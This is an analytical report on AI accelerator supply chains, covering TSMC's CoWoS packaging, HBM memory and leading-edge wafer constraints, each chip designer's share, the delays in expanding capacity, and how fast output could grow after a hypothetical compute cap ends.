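Quarterly spending grew even more, from $3.2 billion at the start of 2024 to $17.4 billion at the end of 2025. Memory's share of the yearly total rose from 55% to 60%, largely because newer chips carry much more memory. Epoch AI's totals cover only the cost of producing the chips, not servers, networking, cooling or buildings, so they are not comparable to cloud companies' capital expenditure.

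The stage that limits chip output need not be the one with the highest spending. In 2024, memory took more than half of the money and packaging only $4.0 billion, or 18% of the total, yet a chip could not ship without a CoWoS packaging slot. Because packaging is a small share of the total cost, higher prices would do little to reduce demand for it. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that TSMC was considering a 20% price increase for CoWoS. With the 2025 mix of components, that would raise the total cost of a chip's parts by about 3%.

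### How reliable the sequence is

Packaging supply is the weakest part of the calculation, so the next table holds wafer use constant and varies packaging capacity across the full range of year-end estimates.

| Quarter | Share at lowest capacity | Share at midpoint | Share at highest capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 106% | 99% | 93% |
| Q4 2025 | 90% | 84% | 78% |

Use can't exceed 100% of capacity, so the 106% figure means that either capacity was higher than the lowest estimate or Epoch AI overestimated use in that quarter. But even the lowest estimate of the share of capacity used in the first quarter is above the highest for the fourth. If the estimates of use are about right, packaging capacity became less scarce during 2025.

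The date of the change is much less certain. TSMC's capacity grows in steps, as machines arrive and start working, rather than in a straight line. If capacity in the second quarter had stayed at its first-quarter average, the designers would have used 99% of it instead of 83%, and the apparent easing would have come at least a quarter later.

These estimates depend on the model's assumptions. In an earlier version, Epoch AI assumed a 16-week lag for logic and estimated that the designers used over 90% of CoWoS supply and 12% of advanced logic in 2025, compared with 87% and 10% in the current version. Much of the difference in packaging comes from the choice of months. The earlier version compared chips with supply from about November 2024 to November 2025, when 580,000 to 625,000 wafers were available. The current version uses the calendar year, with a supply of about 644,000. Dividing the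 current estimate of use, about 560,000 wafers, by the midpoint of the earlier supply range gives 93%. The ranking of the stages is the same in both versions, with logic far below the others, but a difference of a few percentage points between packaging and memory means little.

The designers' 97% share of world HBM supply in the fourth quarter of 2025 includes HBM that Nvidia had bought but not yet put into chips. If this HBM made up half of the data-centre share of Nvidia's raw materials, it would be worth about $1.4 billion. Epoch AI assigns 70% of that stock to the fourth quarter, which is $1.0 billion, or 9% of world supply. Without it, the designers' share would be about 88%.

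The unused memory was more likely a stockpile than a sign that packaging was the limit, as it normally would be. Nvidia said it was ordering early to secure parts with long lead times, and SK Hynix and Micron had sold out for the year. Memory probably limited how fast Nvidia could plan to grow, even if no packaging line was idle for lack of it in December.

The model also can't detect a shortage of something it doesn't track. Accelerators need package substrates, many of which use an insulating film called ABF, and then servers, networking equipment and power. According to Wallstreetcn, an analyst on TSMC's October 2026 call asked about power, financing, HBM, ABF and packaging, and mentioned a shortage of lasers for networking. If one of these untracked items were the binding constraint, stocks of finished or nearly finished chips should grow. Nvidia's $8.8 billion of finished goods in January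 2026 is weak evidence of such a constraint, because more than a quarter of it was H200s that Nvidia probably hoped to sell in China.

TSMC has its own reason to look for such stocks, because it would be left with empty fabs if customers bought chips they could not install. Wei said in July 2026 that the company checked the buildings, locations and server racks of AI data centres. By October it had also sent a team to look at construction and power supply in the United States, and it reported good results. This suggests that power was not yet holding back chip production, though it could still have delayed the switching on of some chips. That delay matters as much as a chip shortage for estimates of usable computing power.

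### Why packaging and wafers were both short in 2026

In Epoch AI's estimates, which end in December 2025, packaging looked less tight by the end, but seven months later Wei said TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited its customers' growth. He welcomed Intel's competing process, EMIB-T, because packaging done elsewhere would let TSMC sell more wafers. Companies rarely welcome competitors for work they could do themselves, so this is good evidence that packaging was holding back chip output in mid-2026.

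Both accounts can be right. The 84% share covers only four designers, and others may have used much of the remaining 32,000 or so wafers that quarter. Some of the rest was probably CoWoS-S capacity, and the larger packages of 2026 took up more of each wafer.

Meanwhile, leading-edge wafers had become a harder limit. On its October 2025 call, TSMC described both wafer and packaging capacity for AI as very tight, according to a VectorShift summary. In January 2026, TSMC said it was bringing forward its fab schedules where it could. Wallstreetcn reports that TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its target, but is now building more 3 nm fabs. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) described AI chipmakers as short of both wafers and packaging in July.

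Outbidding other customers has also become less useful. Nvidia's next chips, Rubin, move to 3 nm, where Apple is a large buyer. AI agents have also increased demand for ordinary processors in AI data centres, which use the same advanced wafers as accelerators. If wafers go to accelerators instead of processors that the same data centre needs, the data centre may gain nothing. TSMC said in July that it was working with customers to balance the supply of wafers between the two.

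In October, Wei told reporters and analysts that the gap between wafer supply and demand was still large and that he could not say whether it would widen or narrow, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. The company based this forecast on its own estimate of demand, after considering power supply and its customers' finances. That makes the forecast more convincing than a total of customers' requests, though TSMC still benefits when investors believe demand is strong.

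Two stages can be short at once even if only one is binding. A stage is short if customers want more than it can supply, and binding if expanding it would raise output. Suppose customers want 300,000 chips a month, and there is enough packaging for 180,000, memory for 190,000 and wafers for 200,000. All three stages are short, but only packaging is binding. Expanding packaging by 20% would raise output by only about 6%, to 190,000, because memory would then be the limit.

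When the industry makes several kinds of chip, more than one stage can limit output at once. For example, a hypothetical industry might have 1.2 million memory stacks and 12,000 CoWoS wafers a month, and be able to make two kinds of chip.

| Chip | Memory stacks per chip | Packages per CoWoS wafer | Output if the industry makes only this chip | Binding stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 20 | 150,000 | Memory |
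| B | 4 | 10 | 120,000 | Packaging |

The industry can make the most chips by producing 120,000 of A and 60,000 of B, a total of 180,000, which uses all the memory and packaging. If designers adjusted the mix, 10% more packaging would then raise output by about 4%, and 10% more memory would raise it by about 6%. Raising output by the full 10% would take 10% more of both, so both memory and packaging are bottlenecks.

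If a compute cap collapsed when several stages were about equally tight, a government that paid only for new packaging lines would probably get a smaller increase in chips than in packaging capacity. This inference from a simple calculation would fail if companies had kept large stocks of memory and computing dies through the cap. Packaging could then turn those stocks into chips as quickly as new lines opened, much as TSMC planned to do with Nvidia's stored wafers in 2023.

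## Counting Google's, Amazon's and other custom chips alongside Nvidia's

One designer's growth is a poor measure of the industry's when several designers share the same packaging lines, memory and wafers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's use of CoWoS wafers doubled from 2024 to 2025, while total supply grew by a factor of 1.8, so Nvidia's growth overstated the industry's. In 2027 it would probably understate it. Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia's demand for CoWoS wafers to grow by a factor of about 1.5 that year and total demand by a factor of 1.9, according to 华尔街见闻's *谁在抢CoWoS？*, a Chinese article from July 2026.

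Custom chips are harder to count than Nvidia's because the orders are often in a partner's name. Broadcom has long helped Google design TPUs and get them made, and MediaTek, a Taiwanese maker of phone chips, now works on one version. Amazon develops Trainium at its Annapurna Labs division with help from Marvell and Alchip. Adding Google's wafers to Broadcom's counts many of them twice, while counting only Broadcom's misses the TPUs that MediaTek handles.

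### Each designer's share of packaging and memory

The 2024 and 2025 figures below are Epoch AI's estimates of wafers used. The 2026 figures are Morgan Stanley's forecasts of demand, which can exceed what customers receive.

| Designer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 187,000 (53%) | 377,000 (59%) | 780,000 (56%) |
| Google | 51,000 (15%) | 81,000 (13%) | Within Broadcom's 300,000 (22%) and MediaTek's 40,000 (3%) |
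| AMD | 49,000 (14%) | 55,000 (9%) | 130,000 (9%) |
| Amazon | – | about 47,000 (7%) | 88,000 (6%) |
| All customers | 350,000 | 644,000 | 1,384,000 |

Amazon's 2025 figure is the four-company total of about 560,000 wafers minus the figures for the other three designers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 volume that year was 1.085 million chips. That works out to 23 chips per wafer, which is plausible for a chip of that size.

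Analysts disagree most about Google. JP Morgan estimated Broadcom's use at 70,000 wafers in 2024 and 96,000 in 2025, well above Epoch AI's figures for TPUs. Broadcom also makes custom chips for Meta, which may explain part of the gap. Epoch AI probably undercounts Google's and Amazon's chips slightly because it does not model their stocks of parts.

Forecasts of Nvidia's 2026 wafers also vary widely. KeyBanc expects 650,000, according to Rallies' *Nvidia Cuts Rubin GPU Output Forecast to 1.5M Units*, and JPMorgan expects 700,000, according to iTiger. DIGITIMES reported bookings of 800,000 to 850,000, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*. These figures are 1.7 to 2.3 times Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. KeyBanc seems to start from a similar 2025 figure, since its growth rate of 76% implies 369,000 wafers that year.

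Some of these wafers will be used for CPUs instead of accelerators. Nvidia's Vera CPUs will need more than 100,000, and AMD's Venice CPUs will need 50,000 in 2026 and 270,000 in 2027. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reported that Morgan Stanley expects AMD's total to rise from 130,000 in 2026 to 530,000 in 2027, partly because of growing demand for CPUs. Without Venice, AMD's demand would grow by a factor of 3.3 instead of 4.1.

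Estimates of memory use agree more closely. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 69% of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value in 2025, and TrendForce estimates 68%. Their respective estimates are 8% and 9% for Google, 7% and 10% for AMD, and 6% and 8% for Amazon. In 2024, Nvidia used 46% and the other three together used about 20%.

A rough estimate for 2026 assumes that each designer's ratio of memory share to packaging share stays at its 2025 level. Nvidia's ratio was 69 / 58.5, or 1.18, so its 56% of packaging in 2026 implies about 66% of memory. Applying Google's ratio of about 0.6 to the 25% of packaging that Broadcom and MediaTek want gives 15% of memory, which is too high if Broadcom uses many of its wafers for network chips.

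### How early reservations squeeze later buyers

Chip companies negotiate with TSMC more than a year ahead to secure packaging, according to 华尔街见闻. A designer can commit early to a large order only if it expects to sell the chips, so it helps to have contracts with its own customers. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, described a contract with OpenAI to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of computing in 2027 and an agreement with Meta for 3 gigawatts by the end of 2028, in MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*.

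If TSMC honours early reservations in full, any shortfall falls entirely on later buyers. Suppose TSMC plans 100,000 wafers, one customer has reserved 60,000, and others expect the remaining 40,000. If TSMC makes only 90,000, the others get 30,000, so a 10% shortfall in capacity cuts their supply by 25%.

A customer that has reserved wafers can also keep them when one of its own products is delayed. KeyBanc cut its 2026 forecast for Nvidia's Rubin chips from 2 million to 1.5 million because of HBM4 delays, but still expected Nvidia's packaging allocation to grow by 76% and to support older chips as well. TSMC does adjust its allocations, however, as it did when Amazon obtained more 3 nm capacity in 2026.

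Memory suppliers also favour some customers over others. TrendForce reported that SK Hynix treated Nvidia as its main customer for HBM4 and said it would be difficult to increase supply to Google quickly. Google relied more on Samsung, which supplied over 60% of the HBM it received through Broadcom in 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *Samsung's HBM3E performance leap propels it to become primary supplier*. Samsung spent most of that year waiting for Nvidia's approval, so Google was probably using memory that Nvidia could not yet buy.

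### The reported cut to Google's 2026 TPU target

Google cut its 2026 production target from about 4 million TPUs to 3 million because Nvidia had priority on TSMC's packaging lines, according to a Korea Economic Daily report cited in Briefly's *Here's Why Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Holds the Keys to AI's Explosive Growth*.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, has confirmed a shortage but not this explanation. In February, on Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Sundar Pichai said he expected supply to be short all year and named power, land and the supply chain as constraints. On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), he said that cloud revenue would have been higher if Google could have met demand, and that Google would start delivering TPUs to some customers' own data centres. In June he told investors that demand was "meaningfully exceeding our available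 supply", according to Google's *Alphabet investor presentation* (2026). He did not mention packaging or a target for TPUs in any of these remarks.

Broadcom's statements fit the report somewhat better. In December 2025 it saw no obvious bottleneck in 2 nm and 3 nm wafers, but it was building its own packaging plant in Singapore to secure supply, according to StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Packaging may not have been the only limit, since Liu and Chen also named memory in *Google TPU demand remains strong, but CoWoS and memory cap 2026 production*. Engineering changes by Google also reportedly delayed one TPU's tape-out, when the finished design goes to the fab, until about mid-2026 (Liu and Chen, in *Google's chip revisions raise questions for MediaTek's growth plans*).

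Even the lower target of 3 million would have required rapid growth. Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* reports that forecasts for 2026 had jumped from about 2 million to 4 million, so 3 million was still 50% above the earlier figure. Epoch AI estimates that Google's volume in the first quarter was 441,000. Google would have needed to average about 850,000 in each remaining quarter to reach 3 million, or nearly 1.2 million to reach 4 million.

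A supplier expected MediaTek's 180,000 wafers of packaging in 2027 to make 3.6 million TPUs, or 20 per wafer, according to 华尔街见闻. At that rate, the million TPUs in the reported cut would have needed 50,000 wafers, less than 4% of Morgan Stanley's figure for total demand in 2026. The cut is plausible, but it is too poorly documented to show how short packaging was.

### Moving wafers from one chip to another

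Because chips differ in size, speed and memory, the same packaging line can produce very different amounts of computing power. If enough logic wafers are available,

total speed = speed per chip × the smaller of (CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer) and (memory supply / memory per chip)

The next table covers three chips, with 10,000 CoWoS wafers allotted to each. Peddie gives the speed of Google's Ironwood TPU as 4.6 petaFLOPS (4.6 × 10^15 operations a second) in an 8-bit number format. The other speeds and the packages per wafer are assumed round numbers, and the table does not account for yield.

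| Chip | Packages per wafer | Speed per chip (petaFLOPS) | Memory per chip | Chips | Total speed (petaFLOPS) | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large GPU | 16 | 5.0 | 288 GB | 160,000 | 800,000 | 46 million GB |
| Ironwood-like TPU | 20 | 4.6 | 192 GB | 200,000 | 920,000 | 38 million GB |
| Older GPU | 25 | 2.0 | 80 GB | 250,000 | 500,000 | 20 million GB |

Moving the wafers from the large GPU to the TPU produces 25% more chips and 15% more computing power. Moving them to the older GPU produces 56% more chips but 38% less computing power, so an analyst who counted only chips would report an increase when computing power had fallen.

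If a memory shortage left only 30 million GB available, the industry could make about 104,000 large GPUs or 156,000 TPUs, and the TPU's advantage in total speed would grow from 15% to 38%. Packaging would still limit the older GPU, so its total would stay the same and almost match the large GPU's. These totals use peak speeds, but large AI models may run less efficiently on chips with less memory, which would reduce the TPU's real advantage.

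### Whether competition raised total supply

More buyers could make TSMC more willing to expand, since a production line that loses one customer can serve another. Some evidence for this comes from late 2023, when AMD, Broadcom, Marvell and Apple placed extra orders and TSMC reportedly raised its 2024 packaging target by about a fifth. But Nvidia, which held almost 60% of the capacity, had just confirmed its own expansion, as TrendForce noted, and could have prompted the increase on its own.

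In 2025 most of the new supply went to Nvidia. AMD's use of CoWoS wafers grew by 12% and Google's by 59%, while total supply grew by 84%, so both companies' shares fell. These figures give little evidence that their demand led TSMC to build much more capacity than it would have built for Nvidia.

The case is stronger for capacity outside TSMC. 华尔街见闻 expects ASE and SPIL together to grow from 30,000 wafers per month at the end of 2026 to 50,000 a year later, and Amkor from 20,000 to 30,000. UBS expects the whole industry to grow from 160,000 to 250,000. If both forecasts are right, these three firms will supply a third of the increase. AMD plans to send its Venice processors to them, which should leave more of TSMC's lines for accelerators.

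These firms are taking on the packaging of custom chips more slowly. iTiger reported that ASE and Amkor were still seeking certification to package TPUs, and that JPMorgan expected no significant TPU shipments from such firms in 2026.

Intel offers a different process, EMIB, which embeds small silicon bridges in the package substrate instead of using a large interposer. It uses a fifth to a third as much silicon as CoWoS. Google has reportedly ordered enough EMIB capacity for more than 3 million TPUs in 2028, which would be 20% to 25% of the 12 million to 15 million ninth-generation TPUs that analysts at Fubon think it wants. The analysts doubt that TSMC alone could supply so many, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*.

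Intel has not yet shown that it can package accelerators for outside customers at this scale. Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly books Intel for more than 3 million TPUs in 2028* found no named outside AI customer using EMIB in volume production. In the first quarter of 2026, outside customers provided only $174 million of Intel's $5.4 billion in foundry revenue. Custom chips that need less memory bandwidth can adopt EMIB sooner than the GPUs that need the most, which will probably stay on CoWoS longer.

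Through 2025, competition therefore probably did little more than divide up supply, but it is now helping to pay for production lines that TSMC would not have built. Those lines will raise chip output only if the companies using them can also get memory.

### Directing all capacity to one design

After a cap collapsed, a government could try to raise output without building new plants by using every packaging line for the same chip design. If 10,000 wafers had been split equally among the three chips in the example, switching them all to the TPU would raise total speed by 24%. The gain would come only once, and it would require enough memory and logic wafers for the chosen chip. This is an inference from commercial designs, since no government has tried it.

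Packaging lines are also less interchangeable than in the example. JPMorgan's analysts said all TPUs used CoWoS-S, while Nvidia's Blackwell uses CoWoS-L. Switching a line between them could require new equipment or a redesigned chip, followed by more testing.

The production lost in switching could outweigh the gain. If moving a line from the large GPU to the TPU halved its output for three months, the line would lose one and a half months of production, and with a 15% gain it would need another ten months to make that up. A government in a hurry might do better to keep making whichever capable chip most lines already produced, even if another design offered more computing power per wafer.

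## Dating the delay between the demand signal and new capacity

Growth rates describe how fast capacity rises once an expansion is under way. A forecast also needs the length of the delay before that, when customers want more chips but factories can't yet make them. For TSMC's packaging lines in 2023, that delay was from four months to almost two years, depending on which events mark its start and end.

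### The timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| About 20 April 2023 | A customer phones TSMC to ask for much more CoWoS capacity |
| 24 May 2023 | Nvidia forecasts quarterly revenue of $11 billion |
| 5 June 2023 | First report of TSMC's rush orders for packaging tools |
| 20 July 2023 | TSMC says CoWoS capacity will double in 2024 |
| September 2023 | TSMC reportedly raises its tool orders by up to 30% |
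| Late 2023 | A report puts capacity at 15,000 wafers per month, up from 8,000 in mid-2023 |
| 18 July 2024 | TSMC says it has more than doubled capacity since 2023 |

TSMC's managers did not anticipate the surge. On the company's call of 20 April 2023, almost five months after ChatGPT's release, chief financial officer Wendell Huang expected packaging revenue to fall that year because customers wanted less. When an analyst asked about packaging capacity, Wei said a customer had phoned within the previous two days to request a big increase, especially in CoWoS, and that TSMC was "still evaluating" the request.

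The public signal came on 24 May, when NVIDIA (2023) forecast revenue of $11.00 billion for the quarter ending in July. Analysts had expected $7.17 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia data center revenue, outlook strong due to AI infrastructure boom*. Twelve days later, Chen and Chan's *TSMC rushes to increase packaging capacity for Nvidia AI chips* reported the rush orders. By mid-July TSMC was ordering at a faster pace, according to Chen and Shen's *Backend fab toolmakers see short lead-time orders from TSMC*.

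The orders may have begun earlier. In March 2024, TrendForce cited MoneyDJ's sources as saying that TSMC had resumed buying CoWoS equipment in April 2023, with further waves in June and October. An April order is hard to reconcile with Wei's "still evaluating" remark, unless TSMC placed it in the last days of the month. The June date is more reliable because it comes from a report written at the time.

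The promise to double capacity was also ambiguous. On the July 2023 call, Wei said that "roughly probably 2x of the capacity will be added", which could mean tripling it. TSMC later corrected the transcript to say that CoWoS capacity would double in 2024 compared with 2023. The plan that Tom's Hardware reported in July 2023, for 14,500 to 16,600 wafers per month at the end of 2024, would have doubled capacity only in comparison with the mid-2023 level of 8,000.

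### Choosing the start and the end

TSMC did not announce when its first added capacity opened. The fourth quarter of 2023 is a reasonable estimate, since capacity seems to have almost doubled between the middle and the end of the year. *HPC orders are booming, TSMC is urgently expanding production*, a blog post from the electronics distributor Chipsmall, forecast new capacity at the end of the year at the earliest. According to TrendForce, Amkor also began to supply extra packaging in the fourth quarter. If TSMC did order tools in April, some could have been running before the fourth quarter.

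The date of the first doubling depends on the base. Capacity rose from 14,500 wafers per month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later, or by about 1,917 a month if it rose steadily. It therefore reached twice a given base after

months from the end of 2023 = (2 × base − 14,500) / 1,917

The mid-2023 base of 8,000 gives 0.8 months, or late January 2024. The end-2023 base of 14,500 gives 7.6 months, or mid-August 2024, though across the full range of year-end estimates that date could fall anywhere from late June to early November. A base of 10,000, which TVBS News reported for 2022, gives late March.

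If chips ship eight weeks after packaging starts, as Epoch AI assumes, the first extra chips from the new capacity would have shipped between late November 2023 and late February 2024.

| Start | First added capacity | First extra chips | Twice the mid-2023 capacity | Twice the end-2023 capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release | 10–13 months | 12–15 months | 14 months | 21 months |
| Customer's phone call | 5–8 months | 7–10 months | 9 months | 16 months |
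| Nvidia's forecast | 4–7 months | 6–9 months | 8 months | 15 months |

The same events could give a delay of 4 months or 21 months, depending on how the delay is defined. A forecast that used either number without its definition could be off by more than a year.

Nvidia's forecast is the easiest starting point to date precisely, but counting from it understates how long TSMC took to respond. A company can forecast revenue only from chips it expects to have. If Nvidia's sales were even through the forecast quarter and packaging began eight weeks before shipment, almost nine-tenths of the quarter's accelerators had already entered packaging by 24 May, when Nvidia issued the forecast. Nvidia and TSMC must therefore have known about much of the demand well before investors did. Counting from ChatGPT's release overstates the delay, because it includes months when customers had not yet asked for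 more capacity.

TSMC's own claim to have doubled capacity is too vague to serve as an end point. In April 2024, Wei said on the *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024) that he expected capacity to "probably more than double" that year. In July, he said on the *Q2 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024) that it had done so. Capacity in mid-July 2024 was about 27,000 wafers per month on the straight-line series, which is 2.2 times the 2023 average but only 1.9 times the level at the end of 2023.

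### The parts of the delay

| Part | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the demand | 30 November 2022 to about 20 April 2023 | 4.6 months |
| Deciding to expand | 20 April to 5 June 2023 | Up to 1.5 months |
| Waiting for tools | From 5 June to between September and December 2023 | 3–6 months |
| Installing and qualifying tools | To the fourth quarter of 2023 | Up to 4 months |
| Packaging the first chips | Eight weeks from the start of production | 1.8 months |

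The first added capacity can't have had both the longest wait for tools and the longest installation time, because together they would run past the end of 2023. Some tools probably arrived early and took longer to install, while others arrived late and were running soon after.

Recognizing the demand and deciding to expand took about six months, or 40% to 50% of the time from ChatGPT's release to the first extra chips. Those six months passed before the first report of rush orders. TSMC decided quickly once a large customer had asked, and it has changed its plans quickly since then. In 2026 it raised its capital budget twice within six months, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

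Installation and qualification are the least well documented part of the delay. In September 2023, after more urgent orders from Nvidia, AMD and Amazon, TechNode's *TSMC's advanced packaging capacity under strain* (2023) reported that TSMC expected its extra tools in the first half of 2024 and mass production in the second half. If deliveries and production starts were spread evenly over those periods, the gap between them would have averaged six months. The first tools of 2023 must have taken less time.

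The March 2024 report implies an even shorter gap, because its estimate of capacity at the end of that year included tools due in the fourth quarter. Either TSMC could start using these tools within weeks, or the estimate counted them as capacity when they arrived. If it counted them on arrival, year-end capacity figures would be some months ahead of what the lines could produce.

Leading-edge fabs take longer to start up. In July 2023, TSMC said it was installing equipment in its first Arizona fab but had too few skilled workers, and it pushed the expected start of production from late 2024 into 2025. The fab made its first engineering wafers, which test the process, in April 2024 and entered high-volume production at the end of that year, as first planned. That was about 17 months after the July announcement, even though the building already existed by then.

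Revenue also lags the start of wafer production. In April 2024, Wei expected TSMC to start making 2 nm chips in the last quarter of 2025 but to earn meaningful revenue from them only around the end of March 2026. He attributed the three-to-six-month gap to the time needed to process the wafers and finish the chips.

In July 2026, TSMC said that developing a new process, building capacity for it and reaching high volume took five to seven years. Most of the steps in the table apply to a process that already works, as CoWoS did in 2023, so that figure would greatly overstate the time needed to expand its capacity.

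### Waiting for tools in 2023 and 2026

Like Tom's Hardware, Chipsmall gives three to six months for packaging tools in mid-2023, but only as an upper limit for some machines and parts. The two may rely on the same source. Chipsmall also reports that TSMC asked its suppliers at the end of June to deliver faster and, unusually, did not press for lower prices.

Later reports give either a lead time or a delivery date, from which an analyst can calculate the wait.

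| Time of order | Expected delivery | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Not given | 3–6 months |
| September 2023 | First half of 2024 | 3–9 months |
| March 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | About 7–9 months |
| July 2026 | Not given | At least 7–9 months |

A wait calculated from a delivery date may be longer than the true lead time, since a buyer can ask for later delivery. Still, lead times seem to have lengthened within a year of the first rush orders, and Chen's figure for July 2026 shows no improvement since. Lead times probably lengthened because the toolmakers had longer queues of orders by 2024, although none of these reports gives the cause.

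At the July 2026 lead time, a tool ordered that month would arrive between February and April 2027 at the earliest. It would then have to be installed, so orders placed later in 2026 could add little to output before the second half of 2027. Chen reported fears of delivery delays because TSMC had still not divided up its orders. Six days later, TSMC said it always prepared capacity with its tool suppliers well in advance and expected no bottlenecks to its expansion plans.

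Both statements can be true, because TSMC may have told toolmakers how many machines it would need in total without deciding which company would build them. Early notice shortens the wait only if toolmakers buy parts or start building before they have firm orders, and a toolmaker that might lose the order to a rival has less reason to do so.

### How the expected end of the shortage moved

| Date | Speaker | Expected end of the shortage |
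|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | C. C. Wei | Probably towards the end of 2024 |
| September 2023 | Mark Liu | In a year and a half, or about March 2025 |
| April 2024 | C. C. Wei | Not in 2024; TSMC would "try very hard" for 2025 |
| July 2024 | C. C. Wei | 2025 or 2026, he hoped |
| June 2026 | C. C. Wei | Not for "a long time" |

Liu, TSMC's chairman at the time, told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the company could meet about 80% of its customers' needs (Shilov, *TSMC*, 2023). He blamed a sudden threefold rise in demand for CoWoS (TrendForce, *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years*, 2023).

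Secondhand accounts can misattribute these forecasts. PCIM's *TSMC CEO predicts chip shortages through 2025* is the source of Wei's "2025 or 2026", but it also says Liu had predicted that the shortage would end in 2024. Wei had made that prediction himself. Liu's forecast of a year and a half from September 2023 runs to March 2025.

In January 2025, TrendForce's *TSMC Set to Expand CoWoS Capacity to Record 75,000 Wafers in 2025* (2025) reported that TSMC still aimed to balance supply and demand in 2025 or 2026. The statements from 2026 are less comparable because they cover chip manufacturing in general, not CoWoS alone. At the June shareholders' meeting, Wei said that demand for AI chips would exceed supply for years (Cabili, *TSMC chief says AI chip demand will outpace supply for years*, 2026). In September, according to TrendForce, Cliff Hou said TSMC was building nearly 20 fabs at once,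 up from four or five in the past, and that this was "still not enough to meet demand".

The forecasts slipped even though TSMC added capacity faster than it had planned. Liu's 80% figure makes it possible to estimate why. If capacity rose steadily in the second half of 2023, it was about 10,400 wafers per month in early September. Meeting 80% of demand then implies demand of

10,400 / 0.8 = 13,000 wafers per month

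TSMC passed that level around mid-November 2023. By March 2025, when Liu had expected the shortage to ease, capacity was about 43,400, more than three times the demand he had described. But the four largest designers used 99% of CoWoS supply that quarter. Demand had grown at least as fast as capacity, so the continuing shortage does not show that TSMC was slow to expand.

The threefold rise in demand that Liu reported is harder to use. If demand had tripled to 13,000 wafers, it would have started at about 4,300, leaving roughly half of the 8,000-wafer capacity idle before the surge. He may have been comparing customers' orders for the following year, not the wafers they needed that month.

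From July 2023 to July 2024, the expected end of the shortage moved later by up to two years. The date when supply meets demand is a poor marker for the end of the construction delay because it also depends on future demand. On the July 2023 call, Liu said TSMC could not tell whether the sudden demand would continue or flatten out in the following year.

### What a prepared actor could skip

A company or government that expected a compute cap to collapse could avoid most of the delay seen in 2023, because it would not need months to recognise the demand and could approve an expansion plan in advance. The following points are inferences from TSMC's experience.

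In 2023, TSMC already had buildings for the new tools, so its delay did not include construction time. It had opened its Zhunan packaging plant and was adding equipment at its Taichung plant, according to TrendForce's *Facing CoWoS Shortage, TSMC's Taichung Plant Joins Capacity Support* (2023). An actor without such buildings would have to add the time to construct them.

Having the tools ready would save the next most time. An actor could order them before the cap ended, keep old ones in working order, or take them from other products. Wei said on a July 2024 call that all versions of CoWoS could use some of the same tools but that each version also needed its own. The overlap is greater in wafer production. Huang said on the same call that TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm processes had over 90% of their tools in common, and that the fabs stood next to each other, which made conversion easy.

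Keeping experienced technicians can shorten installation, but packaging still takes about eight weeks. The table combines these steps for an actor that has suitable buildings and decides to expand on the day the cap collapses. The first row is based on the six to nine months between the first reported rush orders of 2023 and the first extra chips, with 2023 tool lead times replaced by those of 2026.

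| What the actor already has | Time to the first extra chips |
|---|---|
| Buildings only | 10–12 months |
| Buildings, uninstalled tools, computing dies and memory | 3–8 months |
| Working packaging lines, computing dies and memory | 2 months |
| Working packaging lines and computing dies, but no memory | More than 8 months |

The delay in the last row is so long because HBM takes more than two quarters to produce, and the eight weeks of packaging can begin only after that. Preparing the packaging lines alone would therefore save only a few months, while a stock of memory and dies would let the same lines deliver chips almost at once.

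Such preparations might be visible. In 2023, trade journalists learned of TSMC's rush orders from toolmakers months before most of the machines could have arrived. If tool orders leaked as easily under a cap, they could warn other countries that someone was preparing to expand. Using old tools from storage would involve no orders to leak, so inspectors would have to count those tools as well.

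## Comparing build times for packaging plants and chip fabs

TSMC could add packaging capacity within months in 2023 because it already had a new building to put the tools in. It opened Advanced Backend Fab 6, its largest packaging plant, on 8 June, three days after the first report of its rush orders. Construction had started in 2020 (TSMC, 2023). TSMC has recently taken about two years to bring a new packaging plant from ground-breaking to volume production, and at least three years for a leading-edge fab.

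### Dates for seven plants

The table gives the same four milestones for each plant. Tool move-in is the arrival of the first production machines.

| Plant | Decision | Ground-breaking | Tool move-in | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Backend Fab 6, Zhunan (packaging) | By 2020 | 2020 | Before June 2023 | Opened June 2023 |
| Chiayi, first plant to open (packaging) | Announced March 2024 | May 2024 (planned) | August 2025 (planned) | June 2026 |
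| Former Innolux factory, Tainan (packaging) | Bought August 2024 | Not needed | April 2025 (planned) | Second half of 2025 (expected) |
| Fab 20, Hsinchu (2 nm) | November 2019 | October 2022 | March 2024 | Q4 2025 |
| Fab 22, Kaohsiung (2 nm) | June 2022 | October 2022 | November 2024 | Q4 2025 |
| Arizona fab 1 (4 nm) | 2020 | April 2021 | Under way by July 2023 | Q4 2024 |
| Arizona fab 2 (3 nm) | By July 2023 | Before 2026 | 2026 | Second half of 2027 (planned) |

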